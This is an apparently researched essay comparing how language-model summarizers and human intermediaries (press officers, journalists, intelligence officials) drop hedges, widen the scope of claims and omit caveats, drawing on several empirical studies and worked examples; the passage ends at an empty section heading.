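# Do language-model summarizers drop hedges and caveats as human intermediaries do?

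## Hedges, scope limits and caveats, and what it means to lose them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize research papers, condense medical notes, rewrite findings for lay readers and pass results to one another. Press officers, journalists and officials have long served as intermediaries in the same way, and they often leave out the words that mark how certain a claim is and how widely it applies. Researchers have begun to measure whether models leave out the same words, and whether they do so more or less than people. The answer matters most to people who read only the final summary.

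A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot be excluded". Linguists also use the term for expressions of politeness and vagueness, such as "I'm not an expert, but". A scope limit is wording that restricts whom, what or when a claim covers. Naming a sample, a dose or a period can do this, and so can the past tense. Changing "the drug helped" to "the drug helps" extends a claim about the people in one study to anyone who might take the drug.

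A caveat is a separate statement of a limitation, exception or dissent that affects how far to trust a claim. A text can therefore include a caveat and still overstate the claim. In the sample for *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, 428 press releases made causal statements about correlational research, and 62 of those also included a caveat.

### One finding, four summaries

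Take an invented sentence from a report on a sleeping pill:

> Among 84 adults with chronic insomnia, a nightly 2 mg dose for 12 weeks may have helped them fall asleep faster, although a third dropped out.

The hedge is "may have". The scope limits are the 84 adults, their chronic insomnia, the dose, the 12 weeks and the past tense. The caveat is the dropout, which matters because the people who left may have been those the pill didn't help. Here are four summaries of the passage.

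- **Faithful:** In a 12-week trial, 2 mg a night may have helped 84 adults with chronic insomnia fall asleep faster, but a third dropped out.
- **Hedge dropped:** In a 12-week trial, 2 mg a night helped 84 adults with chronic insomnia fall asleep faster, but a third dropped out.
- **Scope widened:** The pill may help people fall asleep faster, but a third of those who tried it dropped out.
- **Claim omitted:** Researchers gave 84 adults with chronic insomnia 2 mg of the pill a night for 12 weeks, and a third dropped out.

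Dropping the hedge turns a possible effect into an established one, though only for the people in the trial. If the summary drops the scope limits instead, it keeps the "may" but extends the claim to anyone who sleeps badly, at any dose and for any length of time. "The pill may help people" is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, and it is an overgeneralization because it is broader than the source's conclusion. Omitting the claim introduces nothing false, but the reader doesn't learn what the trial found. That could be a reasonable choice in a digest of forty trials and a bad one in a note to a doctor about this pill.

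A summary can keep a hedge such as "may" while widening the claim, or keep the sample size while dropping the hedge, so a check for only one of these can miss the loss of the other. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts and noted that the widened claims often contained words such as "suggests" or "may". In one case, the source abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clotting. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The original sentence had no hedge. The model added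 one but left out the 90 days and the osteoarthritis, so a count of hedges alone would rate the summary as more cautious than the source.

### How researchers measure the loss

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. Peters and Chin-Yee code each conclusion as generalized or restricted and compare the summary's code with the source's. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, match each hedge in a clinical note to the claim it modifies (for example, "possible" to "pneumonia") and check what happened to the pair in the model's version. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, show a judge the source and the rewrite side by side, unlabelled, and ask which sounds more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, mark a set of elements in a source text and count how many remain after retelling.

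The methods give different results for the sleeping pill. The last column is based on the assumption that seven elements are marked: the 84 adults, chronic insomnia, the dose, the hedge, faster sleep, the 12 weeks and the dropout.

| Summary | Broad or restricted | Hedge matched to claim | Which sounds surer | Elements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Restricted | Kept | Neither | 7 of 7 |
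| Hedge dropped | Restricted | Removed | The summary | 6 of 7 |
| Scope widened | Broad | Kept | Neither, or judges split | 3 of 7 |
| Claim omitted | No conclusion to code | Claim missing | No claim to compare | 5 of 7 |

The element count ranks the summary that omitted the finding above the one that widened it, and losing a "may" lowers the score no more than losing a dose. How well such a count covers hedges depends on what the researchers marked. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 elements, mostly names, dates, sums, percentages and quotations. They classed only two as hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the second is closer to a caveat. A retelling could lose both and still keep 24 of 26 elements, or 92%, so their separate figures for each type of element are more useful here than the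 total.

Matching hedges to claims handles omission better than the other methods do. Du and colleagues first check whether each diagnosis appears in the model's version. For those that do, they measure how often the model kept the hedge at the same strength, weakened it, dropped it, or strengthened it. Without the first check, a model that left out every doubtful diagnosis could score very well on the hedges that remained.

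Odds ratios come up repeatedly in these studies. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. Odds compare events with non-events, so a coin with a 50% chance of heads has odds of 1 to 1, an example from the primer *What's the Risk*. When an event is common, an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the plain percentages. In a malaria study discussed in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, people who received a subsidy for a diagnostic test had 2.7 times the odds of testing but were only 1.45 times as likely to test. Peters and Chin-Yee describe their odds ratios as "times more likely", which makes the differences sound larger than they are in percentages.

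Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. At 0 the output is close to deterministic, and higher values give more varied text. Peters and Chin-Yee used 0 and 0.7 where they could set it. Belem and colleagues used mainly 1, with a rerun at 0, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

### Sounding sure, being right and being calibrated

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Belem and colleagues give an example from a collection of radiology reports. One report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) among the possible explanations. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report to say that COPD was the explanation. The patient may well have had COPD, which would make the paraphrase true, but it was still a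 certainty distortion, meaning a change in expressed certainty between a source and its rewrite. An increase like this one is called certainty inflation. The radiologist had left other diagnoses open, and a clinician who saw only the paraphrase would have had less reason to look for them.

Calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. Checking calibration requires many claims with known outcomes, whereas certainty distortion can be checked with only two texts.

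Fidelity to the source can even conflict with accuracy. Suppose the scientists in some field write "may" about findings that hold up nine times in ten. A model that deleted every "may" would bring the wording closer to the facts but misrepresent every source it summarized. Readers could not tell from the summaries whether the field's hedges had been warranted.

### Faithful to the source, or supported by the evidence

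Summarization researchers were separating fidelity from truth before chatbots were in wide use. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles for content that the article did not support. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary both correctly added "2016". The same model also got the candidate's name wrong, calling him Zac Goldwin. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, but in the summaries people checked, more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong.

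They also found that measures of entailment tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than the usual scores, which measure how closely a summary's wording resembles a reference summary. A source entails a summary if the summary must be true whenever the source is. In the sleeping pill example, "may have helped" does not entail "helped", so the summary without the hedge fails the test. The summary with the widened scope also fails, because a claim about 84 adults does not entail a claim about people in general, even with a "may" in front of it. But if the faithful summary loses only the words about the dropout, it still passes, because everything left follows from the source. An entailment test can therefore detect a lost hedge or a widened scope, but not a lost caveat.

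Whether the evidence warrants a claim is a separate question, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not try to answer. They judged summaries against the original texts, and by their own coding 20 of the 100 medical abstracts they used already had a broad conclusion. A model that repeated those 20 conclusions exactly would have made no error on their measure, however weak the evidence behind them.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied abstracts with spin, where the source itself claims more benefit from a treatment than the results support. One abstract describes a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer, in which the difference between two treatments in time to progression could easily be due to chance (P = 0.43). The abstract nevertheless concludes that the newer treatment was "at least as effective" as the other, with results "slightly favoring" it. A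 matched version without the spin concludes that the newer treatment was not more effective.

Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 such pairs and asked for summaries that a fifth-grader could read. Three models then rated, from the summaries alone, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings were about 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had been spun. This is good evidence that the overclaim survived the rewriting, although the raters were models and patients might draw different conclusions. Comparing a summary with its source would find little wrong with a model that repeated the spun conclusion, because the comparison captures only errors the intermediary adds and misses the author's errors, which also reach the reader.

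### Is leaving things out the whole point?

One could object that a summary is supposed to leave things out. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998), an early and influential analysis of the task, defined a summary as a reduction of the source "by selection and/or generalisation" on what is important in it. What counts as important depends on who will read the summary and why, and Sparck Jones thought a general-purpose summary was an illusion. On this view, leaving the dose of a sleeping pill out of a summary for newspaper readers is not a failure.

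In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch criticizes Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of summaries with abstracts. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious things scientists write, that scientists generalize far more freely in the discussion sections of the same papers, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. He concludes that counting departures from an abstract's wording measures how closely a summary follows the text, but can't distinguish exaggeration from inferences most scientists would be happy to make.

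He has a strong case on scope. Generalization is part of Sparck Jones's definition of summarizing, and Peters and Chin-Yee grant that a generic claim can be warranted and help a lay reader. Their narrower objection is that someone who asks only for a summary of a text has not asked for the model's inferences from it. That seems right when a summary replaces "84 adults with chronic insomnia" with "people", but rather fussy when it uses "adults with insomnia" instead.

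The objection is much weaker for hedges, because deleting "may" neither selects which claims to pass on nor generalizes them by stating them in less detail. The summarizer has already selected the claim and kept its level of detail, but has changed what the author claimed. Deleting the word also saves almost no space.

Caveats are the hard case. Leaving out the dropout is plainly selection, and every remaining word is still true, but a reader who knew about it would trust the finding less. Someone who has only the digest would not know to look for it, even though it takes just a minute to find in the original.

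## What press officers, journalists and officials do to hedges

It is not settled how often people inflate scientific findings when they pass them on. Belem and colleagues put the figure at around 30%, citing three studies. Those studies compared different pairs of texts and coded different things, and only one rated how certain the wording sounded. Another study, of more than 6,000 findings, concluded that news stories sound less certain on average than the abstracts they report.

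### Where exaggeration enters health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, traced 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 back to their journal articles and forward to 668 national news stories. They looked for advice more direct than any in the article, for conclusions about people from research on animals or cells, and for causal claims from correlational research.

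They ranked causal claims on a seven-point scale. In their example, wine "is associated with" cancer near the bottom of the scale, "might increase" the risk further up, and "increases" it at the top. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the strongest statement in the journal article's abstract or discussion. Because they included the discussion, Grawitch's complaint about comparing summaries only with cautious abstracts doesn't apply.

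Of the press releases, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the article, 40% gave more direct advice, and 36% went further in applying non-human research to people. In the news stories, the shares were 39%, 36% and 47%, respectively.

Most of the inflated causal claims in news stories were already inflated in the press release. When a press release inflated its causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. (The odds ratio is 20, but the percentage is only four and a half times as high.) At those rates, about 75 of the roughly 105 stories with an inflated causal claim followed an inflated press release.

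The 33% figure covers all claims that got stronger, so it doesn't show how often press officers deleted hedges. A press officer who changes "might increase" to "increases" deletes a hedge and moves the claim up the scale. Changing "is associated with" to "might increase" also moves the claim up the scale, but it adds a hedge.

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner's team then applied the same coding to 534 press releases from eight journals, including the Lancet, the BMJ and Nature, and to 582 news stories. The journals exaggerated less than the universities had, with 21% of their press releases inflating the causal claim and 23% the advice. The news stories inflated advice less often than those in the university sample (27% against 36%), but 38% inflated the causal claim, almost the same share as in that sample.

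The paper concludes that press releases appear to be the main source of exaggeration in the news. That conclusion fits the universities better than the journals. The paper's rates imply that, in stories about journal research, a little under half of the inflated causal claims and about three-quarters of the inflated advice appeared where the press release had not inflated its own.

Work on cancer genetics also suggests that some distortion happens in the newsroom. In *Lost in Translation?*, Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009) compared 23 press releases with 71 resulting news stories on how deterministic their claims were, meaning roughly how firmly they tied a gene to an outcome. According to Sumner and colleagues, two-thirds of the claims in the press releases were at least as deterministic as those in the news, so the news went further in about a third. Sumner and colleagues add that the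 study did not check the press releases against the papers, so it could not detect earlier exaggeration. The same three researchers also examined news reports from 2004 to 2007. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010), the main distortion seemed to occur between press release and story, although the writing of press releases also introduced plenty of errors.

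Some overclaiming starts with the scientists. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* reports that press releases and news tend to stress the benefits of experimental treatments, and links this tendency to spin in the conclusions of the journal articles' abstracts. Sumner and colleagues note that only four of the 41 news stories in that study contained spin that was absent from the abstract. Journalists who print spin mostly repeat an overclaim from the abstract, much as the models did with the spun abstracts that Yun and colleagues gave them.

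The text that reporters start from matters so much partly because they often copy it. In *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases*, Taylor, Long and colleagues (2015) collected 312 news reports on one paper that had found a modest link between processed meat and pancreatic cancer. Three texts appeared to account for the content of more than 85% of the reports: the journal's press release, a BBC story and a page on NHS Choices, a British public health website. Many reports were verbatim or moderately edited copies. The NHS Choices page met 10 of the 11 criteria on the researchers' quality checklist and the press release met 5, so how well a newspaper informed its readers depended heavily on which text its reporter had used.

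### Certainty goes down as well as up

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, come closest to measuring certainty inflation. They paired about 800 findings from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science with the same findings in science news or tweets. People with a degree in the field or a related one rated how certain each text sounded on a four-point scale. The news story or tweet sounded more certain than the paper in 33% of pairs.

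But the rating changed in 60% of pairs, so it must have fallen in about 27%. On these figures, people often change how much certainty is expressed, but they raise it only slightly more often than they lower it.

A public version of a finding can claim more than the paper did while sounding less certain. Wührl and colleagues cite a paper that reported a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The public version warned that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. It extended the finding from fathers to parents and from adolescents to children, and turned a correlation into a cause, but the added "could" made it sound less certain than the paper.

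The tendency is much clearer for scope. Here the raters saw both texts together and judged which was more general. News stories were more general in 42.5% of pairs and more specific in 28.5%, while tweets were more general in 67.4% and more specific in 16.5%.

There are two reasons to think that 33% is too high for reports in general. First, the raters didn't agree well, with an average correlation of 0.44 between two people's certainty ratings. Each text got its own rating, so a disagreement between raters can look like a difference between texts, and even two identical sentences might be counted as changed. Second, Wührl and colleagues left out pairs in which the report almost repeated the paper's wording, and the writer was most likely to have kept the hedge in those pairs.

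They then trained classifiers on the ratings and ran them on a far larger collection of 35,150 paper-news pairs and 72,032 paper-tweet pairs. The classifiers rated the vast majority of tweets as more certain than the papers, with a weaker effect in news. This is hard to reconcile with the human ratings, in which certainty rose equally often in news and tweets.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found the opposite for news. They matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with descriptions of the same findings in US news outlets, and scored the certainty of each with a language model they had trained on human ratings. The news versions scored lower for certainty after they controlled for field, journal, sentence length, readability and other factors.

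Some of the drop in certainty arises because journalists tend to round numbers and add words like "roughly", which Pei and Jurgens count as uncertainty. Reading that roughly 250 people took part in a study is less precise, but it gives a reader no reason to doubt the result. Journalists were also more likely than scientists to leave out phrases that express the researchers' own doubt, such as "we suspect". The average therefore hides a loss of the hedges that matter most for deciding whether to trust a claim.

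Pei and Jurgens may have reached a different result from Sumner's team partly because they examined different sentences. Pei and Jurgens took clauses that followed verbs such as "find" or "conclude" from anywhere in a story, and kept those that shared enough words with the abstract. Sumner's team coded the headline and the first two sentences. A story that opens with a bold claim and reports the study more carefully later would count as exaggerated for Sumner's team and might well count as cautious for Pei and Jurgens. If this explains the difference, people who read only the headline see the exaggerated claim.

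The scoring model is another weak point, since its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings. Belem and colleagues tested similar classifiers on pairs of texts whose certainty they had deliberately shifted, and found that the classifiers often missed the change because they gave nearly everything a high score. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 6,586 pairs, but the result would still be skewed if the model consistently scored journalistic style too high or too low.

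| Study | Texts compared | What the researchers coded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brechman and colleagues | Press release and news | How deterministic a claim is | Higher in about a third |
| Sumner and colleagues | Paper, university press release and news | Strength of causal claims | Higher in 33% of press releases and 39% of stories |
| *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* | Paper, journal press release and news | Strength of causal claims | Higher in 21% of press releases and 38% of stories |
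| Wührl and colleagues | Paper and news or tweet | Rated certainty | Higher in 33%, lower in about 27% |
| Pei and Jurgens | Abstract and news | Certainty scored by a model | Lower on average |

In these studies, people made a claim stronger in some respect roughly 30% of the time. None of the studies directly counted how often people deleted a hedge, so the 30% figure is a poor estimate of that.

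### What happens when the press release is more careful

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner's team combined their university and journal samples from 2011 and found caveats in only about one in seven of the relevant press releases. Journalists often kept caveats and didn't seem to be put off by them, though press officers might reasonably fear otherwise. When a press release had a caveat about its causal claim, 46% of the stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Press releases with such caveats also got coverage more often (63% against 47%), though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

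Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this by editing press releases before journalists saw them. Nine UK press offices at universities, journals and research funders sent in their drafts, and the researchers assigned 312 of them at random to one of four groups:

- **Wording matched to the evidence:** the headline and main claims got "may", "might" or "is associated with" if the study was correlational, and plain causal wording if it was an experiment.
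- **Statement about cause and effect:** the researchers inserted a sentence on what the study could establish, for example that it "does not allow us to conclude that drinking wine caused the increased cancer risk".
- **Both changes**
- **Control:** the researchers only suggested a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Two researchers then coded the 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group each press release belonged to.

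The randomized comparison showed little effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories where the researchers had tried to change the wording and 52% where they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers detected no effect on the main claims. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories where the researchers had suggested one and 10% where they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

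The groups ended up too similar for a sensitive test. Press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested statements, and many drafts were cautious before anyone edited them. Among press releases on observational studies, 91% of those whose wording the researchers had tried to change had a cautious main claim, compared with 82% of the others.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared stories by what the press release contained, whichever group it was in. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the press release included one, and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomized, and press offices that accept caveats may be unusual in other ways. But the randomized comparison, though imprecise, suggests a similar figure. The researchers' suggestions raised the share of press releases with a statement by 23 percentage points, from 17% to 40%, and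 the share of stories with one by 5 points, which works out at roughly one story in five.

One in five is well below the 46% in the earlier data. This is probably because Sumner's team counted any caveat about a causal claim, while Adams and colleagues counted only statements about whether the study could show cause and effect. Even so, most journalists whose source material included a caveat left it out.

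Hedges in the main claim were more likely to reach the news story. For observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the press release did, compared with 34% when the press release made a strong one. Adams and colleagues infer that journalists respond to how cautious a claim sounds rather than to the design of the study. If so, a press officer who wants to convey doubt to readers would do better to put "may" in the headline than to add a paragraph about confounding at the end.

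News coverage did not fall detectably. News outlets covered 55% of press releases whether or not the researchers had tried to change the wording. They covered 53% of releases when the researchers had suggested a statement and 56% when they had not.

The trial also shows that the human baseline changes over time. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of these offices' press releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about cause, but over 30% of the drafts in the trial had one before any editing. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), from the same group of researchers, describes a related improvement. The 2011 figures of 33% and 21% may therefore be too high for press officers now.

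### Uncertainty absorption

Organizations also lose uncertainty when they circulate information internally. In *Organizations* (1958), a founding work of organization theory, James March and Herbert Simon called this process "uncertainty absorption". It occurs when someone draws inferences from evidence and then passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. In one of their examples, staff turn survey questionnaires into printed tables, and the people who receive the tables never see the questionnaires.

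The recipient of such a message can do little to judge whether it is correct. She can check that it is consistent with itself and with other messages, but otherwise has to rely on what she knows about the people who produced it and their biases. March and Simon saw that this gives those people influence, because others treat their inferences as facts when making decisions.

Absorption can leave some signs of doubt in place. An analyst can omit the evidence and still write "we assess that" before the conclusion. Those words matter more when the evidence is missing, since the recipient may have no other sign that the statement is an inference.

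In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs and released an unclassified white paper for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its report of July 2004. An article in the archive of Global Policy Forum quotes some of the changes:

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin, and VX" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
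| "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" (CW stands for chemical weapons) | Left out |

Removing "we assess" turned a judgment into a statement of fact. Without the caveat about the stockpile, readers couldn't tell how thin the evidence was. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that the white paper also omitted key dissents about Iraq's weapons capabilities, and in one case included threatening language that was not in the classified version. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, who could not read the more carefully worded original.

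The estimate was itself a summary, so restoring its caveats would not have made the white paper reliable. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The public therefore got conclusions that had already gone beyond the evidence, now stated with more certainty. Comparing the white paper with the estimate would have revealed only the later loss of caveats, just as comparing a news story with a press release misses what the press officer changed.

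This single case is well known because its outcome was so bad. It shows how wording can change as it leaves an organization, but not how often that happens.

### People who were not asked to preserve meaning

A press officer writes to attract journalists, and a journalist writes for readers who can stop at any moment. The officials who wrote the white paper had to produce a public document from a secret one. None of these people had instructions simply to shorten a text faithfully.

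The incentive to exaggerate in press releases may be weaker than it looks. In the university sample, 57% of press releases with inflated causal claims got news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* reports no evidence that the exaggerations were deliberate. Some may come from trying to write shorter, more direct sentences, and some may be reasonable rephrasing for a different audience.

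A field study can't separate these explanations, because someone could delete the same "may" out of a wish for coverage, a word limit, a judgment about what readers need, or a lapse of attention. Only lapses of attention would be likely to persist in someone who had no audience to attract and was told only to keep the meaning. Belem and colleagues give their models this task when they ask for a paraphrase.

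A model that inflates a third of the findings it paraphrases does so as often as the press officers, though its task gives much less reason to inflate them. A lower rate may only reflect an easier task. Laboratory experiments in which people retell information in a chain allow a closer comparison, as do studies that score news reports alongside model rewrites of the same findings.

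## How often model summaries of research overgeneralize

Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten models to summarize research, and most of them stated conclusions more broadly than the research did. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The number of summaries with a broad conclusion ranged from 19 to 89, depending on the model. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these rates describe older models. The rates also measure how broad the conclusions are, not whether the summaries kept the hedges.

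### The texts, the models and the coding

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts up to December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were medical (the Lancet, the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA and the BMJ). The others were Nature, Science, Nature Human Behaviour and Psychological Science in the Public Interest. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals.

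The ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, LLaMA 2 70B from Meta and Claude 2 from Anthropic. The researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025. They used three prompts, but the counts below come from the plain one, which simply asked for a summary. (A prompt that warned against inaccuracies made most models' conclusions broader, and a temperature of 0 made them narrower.)

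The coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. Each row shows how a summary could introduce one.

| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From particular people to a generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | It "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" (ChatGPT-4) |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of premature heartbeat | It "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
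| From description to recommendation | Findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | The communicators "should consider" more formal designs (Claude 2) |

A text counted as generalized if it had at least one such conclusion, and as restricted otherwise. Two experts coded the texts. A third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 texts as a check. Agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Peters and Chin-Yee mention blinding only for the third researcher, so the other two may have known which texts models had written.

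### Rates on the same 100 medical abstracts

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts with the plain prompt. The last column subtracts the 20 abstracts that were already broad.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Excess over the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 |
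| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 |

Models differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular summary. Across all 4,300 summaries of abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice those for the abstracts themselves, after adjustment for prompt and temperature. The odds were 9 times those for the abstracts with ChatGPT-4o and 39 times with LLaMA 3.3 70B. Measured in percentages rather than odds, broad conclusions were about four and a half times as common in LLaMA's summaries as in the abstracts.

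Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to have broad conclusions. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, had a p-value of 0.047, which misses the 0.025 threshold their methods section sets for this analysis to allow for multiple tests. Only five models meet that threshold. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 broad summaries compared with 20 broad abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference is little evidence that it kept the original scope.

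The gap was wider for full articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the 600 model summaries as in the articles themselves, and almost five times as high as in expert-written summaries of the same articles.

### Net excess and individual changes

Peters and Chin-Yee call the excess in the table "overall algorithmic overgeneralization". It is the number of broad summaries minus the number of broad originals, so a summary that narrows one claim cancels out a summary that widens another. Their other measure, "specific algorithmic overgeneralization", counts the restricted texts whose own summaries were broad. ChatGPT-4o widened the claims of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, for an excess of 45.

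The net figure can hide errors because widened and narrowed conclusions cancel out. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 widened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, so 23 summaries changed the scope of their source, but the net figure is only −3 (the paper prints it as 0). The net figure shows whether a model tends to widen or narrow conclusions across a whole literature, but someone reading a single summary needs to know how often summaries change the scope in either direction.

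Models rarely narrowed conclusions in absolute terms, and Peters and Chin-Yee give this as their reason for concentrating on overgeneralization. But a model can only narrow a broad conclusion, and only 20 of the medical abstracts had one, compared with 80 whose conclusions could be widened. Here are the newer models' rates of narrowing and widening, each as a share of the conclusions where it was possible.

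| Model | Widened, of 80 restricted abstracts | Narrowed, of 20 broad abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

LLaMA 3.3 70B and ChatGPT-4o still have a strong upward bias. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, the two rates are close enough that the models may have changed scope in both directions, and most changes were upward because most of the abstracts were restricted. The percentages in the last column are rough, since a single summary changes them by five points.

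The abstracts from outside medicine fit this explanation. Of those 100, 88 already had a broad conclusion. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals for all 200 abstracts gives between 83 and 91 broad summaries for each of the four older models, which is 5 fewer to 3 more than the number of broad abstracts. This doesn't show that the models were more careful outside medicine, because only 12 of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion to widen. The published results for the newer models cover only medical texts. The study is therefore good evidence about summaries of medical research but provides little evidence about other fields.

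The older models also removed recommendations slightly more often than they added them. On the 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo turned a description into a recommendation 5 times and a recommendation into a description 7 times. For LLaMA 2 70B, the counts were 5 and 10. One would expect the opposite if these models tended to make research sound useful to practitioners.

### How much of this is a change of tense?

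Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by type for the four older models. For every model and prompt, the number of summaries that went from restricted to broad equals the number that went from past to present tense, and the same is true of changes in the other direction. The coding scheme largely explains this, since generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are too. In effect, the rates measure how often summaries introduced a conclusion in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee give no such breakdown for the newer models, but the coders applied the same definitions to them.

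Some of these changes seem harmless. One abstract reported that people often shed the herpes virus HSV-1 after a first genital infection, and that shedding "declined rapidly during the first year". Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the present tense, writing that shedding "is common" at first but declines significantly during the first year. Few doctors would treat a patient differently because of that switch.

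The past tense may also reflect a journal's style more than its authors' caution. Peters and Chin-Yee note that top medical journals tend to prefer it for reporting results. This could explain much of why 20% of the medical abstracts had broad conclusions, compared with 88% of the others. Researchers who publish in Nature and Science seem unlikely to have evidence for a broad conclusion more than four times as often as those who publish in the Lancet. When a model puts a Lancet finding into the present tense, the change may partly be one of house style.

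Other changes given the same code are more serious. A trial in young people with type 2 diabetes found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The model left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it called the drug safe although the abstract's conclusion had not mentioned safety.

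In another case, the abstract reported that among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the larger change is from a correlation to a cause, which their coding scheme has no category for. Sumner's team looked for this kind of exaggeration in press releases.

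The scheme also misses some cases where a summary broadens a claim. GPT-4 Turbo changed a specific claim to a generic in 51 of its 200 summaries, but only 41 summaries went from restricted to broad. At least 10 of the new generics were therefore in summaries of abstracts that already counted as broad. The headline rates include trivial changes and leave out some real ones, and we can't tell which effect is larger without severity ratings.

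### Wider claims that kept or gained a hedge

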